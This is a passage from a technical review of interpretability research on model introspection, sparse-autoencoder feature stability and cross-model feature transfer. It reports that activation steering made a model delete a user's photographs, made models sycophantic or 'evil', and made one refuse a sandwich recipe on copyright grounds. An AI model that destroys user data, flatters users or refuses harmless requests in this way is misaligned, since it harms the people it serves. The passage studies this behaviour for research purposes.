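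The pain direction also changed what the models did. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials when steered with the pain direction, 29% with sadness, 23% with a random direction and none without steering. When the alternative was a switch that did nothing, the effect was less specific to pain, since sadness led to as many deletions.

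"Pain" may not be the best name for what the direction does. It made Llama write words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain, so a model might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list. But a poor label can't explain why the unmodified models mostly answered that nothing had changed.

### Detecting an anomaly

Singh and colleagues question what a successful detection means, because in Lindsey's design "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had otherwise reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "a manipulation of the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish this from an injected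 thought.

This is a good argument against reading "I detect an injected thought" literally, but a weaker one against introspection in general, since a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, and a system could monitor its own state without knowing what had disturbed it. Singh and colleagues accept this last point. They object more broadly that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large, and its reports would be accurate without any representation of a thought. The gates in Gemma are more elaborate than that rule, but nobody has shown that they are fundamentally different from it.

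### What holds across model families

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a shared mechanism. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer. This design rules out a bias towards yes and help from text the model had already written.

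| Model | Correct position | Correct "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

In all three, a group of 32 attention heads influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. The researchers copied the output of the 32 heads from a run with an injection at one position, and the output of the later heads from a run with an injection at another. The model named the position from the later heads' run in about 38 to 40% of trials, and the position from the 32 heads' run in 3 to 5%.

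So noticing an injected concept and specifying what it is are separate steps in more than one model family, but the components involved here differ from those that Macar and colleagues found. In Gemma 3 27B, removing whole attention layers hardly affected detection. This is probably because the tasks differed. Zou and colleagues injected the concept at an earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to the answer, whereas the injection in Gemma continued up to the answer, so the information was already there. The evidence-carrier and gate features have been reported only in Gemma.

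Models do not always detect interventions. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported one in Singh and colleagues' test. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered activations, attention heads and SAE features in eight models from seven families, and the models' reports distinguished real changes from sham ones no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). Selection may explain part of the conflict, since Zou and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that model located most accurately. The form of the answer also matters. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, but its stated confidence distinguished real changes from sham ones somewhat better than chance (AUC 0.647).

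### When a report is missing

A model's denial is weak evidence that a state is absent. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which their two models denied an injection that had taken place. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. The rise was not a general bias toward "yes", because injections lowered the same ratio for ordinary questions whose correct answer was no.

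A model can also fail to report a state that outlasts its cause. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into a Qwen model only during the first turn of a conversation, so any later detection had to rely on stored keys and values. The model reported 0.3% of these injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

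A model that reports more injected concepts is not necessarily detecting more of them, so researchers also run trials without an injection to measure false reports. These trials show that most of the extra detections in Gemma without its refusal direction were real. There is no comparable baseline for Llama's claims of consciousness when researchers suppressed its deception features, because nobody knows how to repeat that experiment with any experience removed.

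## One model, several sparse autoencoders

Macar and colleagues found Gemma's evidence carriers and gates with a single set of transcoders. A second dictionary for the same model would often lack them, so it makes sense to check for them there before looking for such features in another model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Two such SAEs shared 42% of their features for a small model and 30% for a larger one.

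### Matching features by cosine similarity

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers match features by direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Since decoder directions have length 1, it is just their dot product. Suppose SAE A has features a₁ and a₂, and SAE B has b₁ and b₂:

| | b₁ = (0.8, 0.6) | b₂ = (0.28, −0.96) |
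|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | −0.60 |

Matching each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, at similarities above 0.7. If no two features may share a partner, the best matching pairs a₂ with b₁ and a₁ with b₂, for a total similarity of 1.24, against 0.20 for the alternative. With a threshold of 0.7, both features count as reappearing under the first rule, but only a₂ does under the second. In real dictionaries, the two rules give nearly the same result.

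Paulo and Belrose applied the one-to-one rule using the Hungarian algorithm, which can handle large dictionaries. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7, and called the rest orphans. This threshold is far above chance, since the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to a given direction.

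Features that match less closely can respond to unrelated text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features from an SAE trained on 5 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with features from one trained on 500 million. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both responded to comparatives followed by words like "than".

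### What reappears under a new seed

For their main comparison, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each. After getting 42% for the first pair, they trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. The 30% figure comes from SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

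Orphans, the features without a close match in the other SAE, can still have convincing labels. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 for predicting when it fires, compared with an average of 0.72 for these SAEs. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A good label is weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

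Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction within the 0.7 threshold. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and a different model and site, and did not require the encoder directions to match.

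Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. The shares depend on the SAE design:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
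| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The old L1 design is the most reproducible and the worst at reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1 than with TopK, and less agreement in wider dictionaries and in those with more active features per token. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

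An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately while its features are still changing. On Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs came close to the reconstruction quality of a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using a tenth of the data or less. But only 2% of features met the strict matching criterion after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Even these percentages may be too high. In two of the three published example pairs, which come from a ReLU SAE, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same starting values.

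Shared starting values can also make features look more universal than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose therefore suspect that the shared seed made it easier for other researchers to match features between layers in that collection.

### Splitting, absorption and the case against canonical units

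Two SAEs can also disagree because they divide the same concept differently. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures this with features for the first letter of a word. It uses a probe to detect words beginning with L from one SAE feature, then from two. If the second feature improves detection a lot, the SAE has split the concept. In the Gemma Scope SAE tested, this happened for L but not for N. Absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs, is more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

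If two autoencoders trained with different seeds absorb different words, their general features will have different exceptions. But absorption is probably not the main reason features differ between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that allowing fewer active features increases absorption but makes the features more similar across seeds.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument. It calls a set of features canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into smaller ones). The seed experiments count against uniqueness. The paper tests completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

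To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, researchers added features from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing information that the added features carry. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. An SAE for GPT-2 with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in an SAE half that size had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction was also noticeably worse where the phrase occurred. 657 of the larger SAE's features had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

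One test of whether SAE features are atomic used a "meta-SAE", a second SAE trained to rebuild each decoder direction of an SAE with 49,152 features from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini identified a feature from the descriptions of its parts 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

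The evidence that a sparse autoencoder misses features is stronger than the evidence that its features can be split into smaller ones. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found leave much of each feature unexplained. A model could also have a real concept of Einstein whose direction lies near those for science and Germany because the concepts are related. Still, the sparsity rule encourages composite features, as in the red triangle example. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

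### Atomic features

The strongest reply comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that SAEs could disagree even if a model has one true set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that the model's representation of a text x is a sum of a few atoms:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of atom i, zᵢ(x) is its strength, and at most K of the M strengths are above zero. Peng and colleagues prove that if texts combine the atoms in enough different ways, a smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least 2K features for some texts.

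In their illustration, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree", but then also needs the word "nosidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" cover both cases more efficiently. By the same reasoning, training favors an SAE that separates "red" from "triangle" if the two often occur apart.

A real SAE probably has far fewer features than there are atoms. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, concerns which atoms it will find. An SAE with m features recovers atom i if

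pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore recover a growing set that starts with the most common atoms.

The guarantee is weak because, if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of m. Quadrupling the dictionary doubles that number but halves the guaranteed share of the dictionary. So the lower agreement that Paulo and Belrose saw in wider dictionaries does not contradict the theory.

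Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE reappear in all larger ones | About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger sizes |
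| SAEs trained on different texts share features that are common in both | 26 to 59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity |
| Large enough SAEs contain both general and specific features | For word beginnings, places and species, average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 features, at every level of generality |

The third prediction is the most surprising, because feature splitting suggests that general features disappear as SAEs grow. Suppose a model has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one feature learns roughly "pet". An SAE with two features does best by learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature fires on all pets. An SAE with three features can learn all three atoms, so it again has one that fires on all pets.

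The Gemini SAEs contained a case like this. In the SAE with 512 features, one feature for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab". The closest equivalent fired on 24% in the SAE with 2,048 features and on 95% in the one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, so splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

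That remedy may have a drawback, since allowing more active features also makes seeds agree less. The theory's guarantee depends on choosing the right limit. Its predictions could also hold without atoms, if training tends to find the most common patterns first. An embedding model produces one vector per text, which is quite different from a residual stream that changes at every token. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, the theory is a plausible account of why common features reappear, but we can't use it to tell whether a given feature of a chat model is an atom.

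### Different features in the same space

Two SAEs can learn features that span the same space even when no individual features match. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, −2, 1)/3, (1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, 1, −2)/3. No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none match at the 0.7 threshold. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The first SAE's direction (1, 0, 0) is ⅔ of the second SAE's first direction plus ⅓ of its second plus ⅔ of its third.

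Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that the unstable features of different SAEs share a space. They computed the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features and used them to approximate the unstable features of another. The approximation was almost as good as with the second SAE's own main directions. The shared space is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, but smaller than the space the stable features span.

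Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 under nearly every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many features into few dimensions is therefore enough to cause instability, though they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

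Unstable features also seem to matter less. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable features also mention word fragments, capitals or punctuation more often. But these results are averages over many features, and unstable features fire on only 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones. A feature for a rare internal state would also fire rarely, so it could easily be unstable.

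The seed test can also reveal a failure that label scores don't reveal. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of stable features fell sharply, but the features could still get high scores for their labels.

### Crowded neighbours

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of feature stability in a single SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three sparsity levels. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Many features were dead at 256, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable.

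The best single predictor of whether a feature was stable across seeds was crowding, its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowding separated stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature fires. Combining six such statistics raised the AUC to 0.87. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be learned with every seed and crowded regions to allow more variation.

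A feature in a crowded region might pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. To check for this, Lim and colleagues compared when matched features fire. The activations of stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best matches, and almost no correlation with those of their second-best matches. The best matches therefore seem to be the same features. This fits with Gerasimov and colleagues' account, which concerns the features that don't reappear.

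### Features just below the cutoff

SAEs trained from different seeds can also differ in which features are active, even when their dictionaries contain much the same information. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features and the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. It sets the third feature to zero. If another SAE gives the equivalent features scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1, it sets the second to zero instead.

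Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this affects attribution graphs, which in this paper map how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. Li trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with six seeds, then rebuilt each feature of one seed as a combination of a few features from another, instead of looking for a single match.

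| Part of the first seed's graph | Features used from the second seed | Score (1 is exact, 0 is no better than an empty graph) |
|---|---|---|
| All features | One partner each | 0.22 |
| All features | Combinations | 0.57 |
| Active features only | Combinations of all features | 0.85 |
| Active features only | Combinations of active features only | 0.47 |

Most of the drop from 0.85 to 0.47 came from features that had narrowly missed the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while a random tenth recovered 11%. A researcher who looks only at active features could therefore conclude that two SAEs describe different computations when they mostly differ in which features near the cutoff pass it. For a study of lasting states, it is safer to use the scores before the cutoff than whether a feature is on or off.

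In another pair of runs, Li kept the same starting values and changed only the order of the training data. The loss was almost as large, at 0.34 compared with 0.38. The other seed experiments that kept the data order fixed may therefore underestimate how much fully independent SAEs disagree.

How an SAE is trained can also change what a feature appears to do. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, the simplest kind to match. They report that on the same base model, deleting such a feature can destroy the prediction of its word with one family of SAEs but have little effect with another. With the LlamaScope SAEs, where the effect was small, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time.

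### A baseline for comparing models

A comparison between two models needs at least two SAEs for each, to show how much two SAEs differ when the model is the same. Suppose 35% of the features in an SAE for one model have a match in an SAE for another model, and 42% have a match in a second SAE for the same model. Most of the mismatch between the two models would then be there even if the models were identical.

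The baseline has to use the same matching rule, dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training as the comparison between models, since each of these changes the result. If researchers match the two models' features by when they fire on the same text, they should measure agreement between seeds the same way. Lim and colleagues' median correlation of 0.90 is a rough guide to what counts as a good match, though it applies only to features that had already passed the direction test.

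Failing to find a feature in a second model is stronger evidence of a difference if the feature reappears reliably across SAEs trained on the first model with different seeds. If it reappears in 30% of seeds, one SAE for the second model would miss it 70% of the time even if the second model were an exact copy. Five independent SAEs would all miss it about 17% of the time. If it reappears in 95% of seeds, a single failure to find it is fairly good evidence that the models differ.

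OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature comes from a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features. Both the TopK design and the large size tend to lower the proportion of features shared by SAEs trained from different seeds. Steering with the feature's direction changed GPT-4o's behavior, and that result holds whether or not another SAE would find the feature. But failing to find it in one SAE of another model would be weak evidence that the model lacks it, unless we knew how often new SAEs of GPT-4o find it.

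## Between transformers of different sizes and families

Two language models don't share a coordinate system, so researchers have to link their features through text that both models read, a map fitted between their activations, or a dictionary trained on both. Some of the agreement they measure can come from the link itself rather than from the models.

### Similar arrangements of features

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same web text, usually 22,500 to 30,000 tokens, through two models. They paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose activations correlated best with it across those tokens. This only works if both models tokenize text the same way. They then removed pairs that mostly fired on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose features had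 no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each most strongly, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

Two features can fire on the same words but relate quite differently to the other features in their models. Lan and colleagues therefore compared the decoder directions of all the remaining pairs jointly, using two measures that do not depend on how each model's coordinates are oriented.

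Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features in one model with the distances between the matching features in another. Suppose that in one model the features for "joy" and "rage" are 0.9 apart, "joy" and "Tuesday" 1.4, and "rage" and "Tuesday" 1.3. In the other model, the corresponding distances are 0.7, 1.2 and 1.1. The distances rank in the same order in both models, so the RSA score, which is their rank correlation, is 1.

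Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is a less strict measure. It reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each model so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the paired features. It finds further pairs of sums in the same way and averages their correlations. Because SVCCA fits the weights to the same features it scores, even unrelated sets correlate slightly. Lan and colleagues therefore also scored the features after pairing them at random.

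They compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. Middle layers were the most alike. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Stretching affects RSA but not SVCCA, so the two arrangements seem to match after some stretching, while the distances differ a good deal.

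Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features whose most strongly activating tokens included words about one subject, such as "rage" for emotions. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each comparison, with the score for random pairing in brackets.

| Group | Feature pairs, Pythia-70M and 160M | Score | Feature pairs, Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
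| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |

These groups were also more alike than random groups of features of the same size. Emotions had the highest score in Pythia, but that score rests on 24 pairs, and the random groups show that small groups score higher by chance. In Gemma, people and roles scored higher than emotions, and countries did not clearly beat random pairing (p = 0.07). The emotion result also covers only features for emotional vocabulary, so it would miss a feature for a state that affects a model while it writes about an unrelated subject, such as tax forms.

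The text alone does not explain the similarity. When Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, about 1% of the pairs passed the filters, and those scored very low. But a low score does not show that two models differ. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model with different seeds and relatively little data averaged only 0.376 when the layers matched, compared with 0.3 for the two Llama models in a late layer.

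Features can also have similar activations without having similar geometry. Some sets of feature pairs had a fairly high average activation correlation, about 0.6, but an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Lan and colleagues did not steer either model, so their results describe the features' geometry and activations but not their effects.

### Moving an SAE through a fitted map

If two models arrange their features similarly, a simple map might carry a feature from one to the other. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. If x_A is the small model's activation and x_B is the large model's activation for the same token, then

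x_A ≈ Px_B + p and x_B ≈ Qx_A + q.

P and Q are tables of weights, and p and q are lists of offsets. Maps of this form are called affine, and using such a map to join two models is called model stitching. Chen and colleagues fitted both maps on web text by minimising the squared error plus a penalty that applies when the maps fail to undo each other.

To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one can map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up:

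f = ReLU(E(Px_B + p) + a) = ReLU(EPx_B + Ep + a)

x̂_B = Q(Df + b) + q = QDf + Qb + q

The result is an ordinary SAE for the large model. Its encoder is EP with offsets Ep + a, and its decoder is QD with offsets Qb + q. Every feature keeps its index, and its decoder direction d becomes Qd.

An SAE transferred from a small model to a larger one cannot write to all of the larger model's dimensions. Suppose the small model has two dimensions, the large one has three, and Q turns (u, v) into (0, u, v). The direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8), and no transferred feature can write to the first coordinate. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so an SAE transferred from the 2B model to the 9B model cannot write to at least 1,280 of them.

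Without further training, the transferred SAEs worked much worse than the originals.

| Models | Variance explained in the small model | Variance explained in the large model after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 89% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 79% | 58% |

The transferred weights worked better as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from them needed 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one that started from random weights. Fitting the map took about 1% of the computation of a full training run. The transfer saves computation overall only if the small model already has an SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that training one takes about two thirds as much computation as training the large model's SAE from scratch, which is more than the transfer saves.

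### Features that survived the map

To see which features transferred, Chen and colleagues had a language model write five variants of each sentence, keeping the grammar and replacing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted a feature as structural if it fired on the original and all five variants, and as semantic otherwise. They then compared each feature's estimated contribution to the next word before and after transfer.

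Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. One reason may be that structural features fire more often. A map that minimises average error has to preserve common directions, but losing a rare one barely increases that error. A feature for an unusual internal state would be at risk of being lost for the same reason.

A few features kept their function after transfer. One feature in GPT-2 small makes an attention head attend to the marker at the start of a text, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred feature did the same to a head. But it also had the opposite effect there, activating attention, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why.

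They also tested steering, using directions computed as the average activation on text in a target language minus the average on English text. The table shows how often the two Gemma 2 models replied in the target language when the prompt did not ask for it.

| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
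| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

The German direction transferred almost perfectly from the small model to 9B, while the Greek one failed almost completely. 9B clearly has a direction that makes it write Greek, so a transfer can fail because of the map. Languages that were more common in the web text generally transferred better, which fits the explanation from average error. Oddly, the French direction from the small model worked far better in 9B than 9B's own. Most likely, something was wrong with 9B's own French direction or with the strength at which Chen and colleagues applied it.

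Steering towards other kinds of instruction, such as writing in capitals, transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the web text they used to fit the map contains none of the markers that separate turns in a chat. A map fitted on web text may therefore be least reliable at the token where the assistant's reply begins. This matters for work on self-reports because several of the readings from Claude and from Martorell and Bianchi's models came from that token.

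### SAEs on fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two models' coordinates initially agree and an SAE trained on one might work on the other without a map. OpenAI relied on this when it used one SAE, trained on GPT-4o's base model, to find the toxic persona feature in fine-tuned versions.

An SAE trained on a base model does not always work on a fine-tuned version of it. Kutsyk and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024), applied public SAEs for two base models to fine-tuned versions of them. On a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned for mathematics, the SAE performed reasonably well. On a Gemma-2b model fine-tuned on Python code, almost every measure of quality got much worse, although some individual features may still have transferred. The base and fine-tuned models' activations also differed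 more for Gemma, with an average cosine similarity for the same token of 0.67, compared with 0.96 for Mistral.

This does not mean that Mistral's features are more robust than Gemma's. The Python model came from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, so it had an extra round of training, and the SAEs, layers and subjects also differed. Kutsyk and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which a little more training restored SAEs that had transferred badly. Before comparing a feature's activity across fine-tuned models, it helps to check how much variance the SAE explains in each, since a feature might appear to weaken only because the SAE no longer fits.

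A feature that carries over to another model can still respond to something unexpected. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues took SAEs trained on Gemma 2B with text and applied them to a related model that also accepts images. A feature labelled as terms for oceanic fauna fired on 77 of 100 pictures of dolphins, but a feature labelled as terms for cloud computing fired on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. The researchers could use the features to classify the pictures, but they did not test whether the features had the same effects in the new model.

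### One dictionary for two model families

Maps like these are harder to fit between model families because the families may split text into different tokens. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models. For each piece of text, it takes an activation from each model, averages the two estimates of each feature's strength, keeps the strongest features, and rebuilds both activations from those strengths. Each feature has one strength but two decoder directions, d_A and d_B, one for each model. In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues used a similar shared dictionary for vision models and called it a Universal SAE.

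Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Despite the title, all four are transformers. Where one model had a single token for "1989" and the other had "198" and "9", they used the activations at "1989" and "9", because both models had processed the same text by then.

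Because the crosscoder computes one strength from both models, a shared feature fires in both by definition. Its activity alone is no evidence that both models represent the concept. One check is the relative length of its two decoder directions:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9 and the feature mostly belongs to model A. But training favours shared features, since they reduce the error for both models. So Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of their 131,072 features for each model and shared the other 90% between them. On artificial data with known concepts, they found more of the concepts that only one model had, but also got more false positives.

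Most of the reserved features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, but a few did. Steering with a Qwen feature made the model repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering against it made the model's answers about Tiananmen Square more truthful. A Llama feature made the model assert American superiority. In GPT-OSS-20B, one feature controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and steering with it made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Another feature that only GPT-OSS-20B had made it say that it was ChatGPT.

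The broad Chinese political feature appeared with all three seeds, and the American one with two. The researchers also found a similar political feature in the DeepSeek model, but this is not an independent replication because DeepSeek built that model on the base version of Qwen3 8B.

### Whether a feature is really missing

A feature reserved for one model is exclusive by design, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested exclusivity another way. They fitted an affine map between the two models, as Chen and colleagues had done, and used it to translate the feature's direction. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. Features with completely different effects got the highest exclusivity score, 5. The reserved features scored higher on average than the most one-sided features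 of an ordinary crosscoder, and the political features all scored 5.

A score of 5 can also mean that the map failed. One Llama feature made the model describe itself as "a floating island resort", but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The map probably lost a rare direction, as it seems to have done with Greek in Gemma, since it would be surprising if Qwen had no representation of floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge part of this problem when they say that an exclusive feature is only one with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have the concept.

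A successful transfer is easier to interpret. The researchers took directions for sycophantic, "evil" and hallucinating behaviour in Llama, which came from averages and not from the crosscoder. For each, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged the same features' Qwen directions, weighted by those similarities:

v_B = (w₁d_B1 + … + w₁₀d_B10) / (w₁ + … + w₁₀).

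No single crosscoder feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three original directions, so the method did not simply pick out an existing "sycophancy" feature. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it flatter the user much as Llama did. This is good evidence that the crosscoder aligned something both models use, because it was not trained to match the effects of steering. Showing that the alignment is specific would also require translating unrelated directions and finding that they do not produce flattery.

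### A shared space that new models can join

Adding a third model to a crosscoder normally means retraining the crosscoder. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026), Kim, Mun and Han built a shared space that more models can join later.

1. They ran the same text through Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, and collected activations from halfway through each model.
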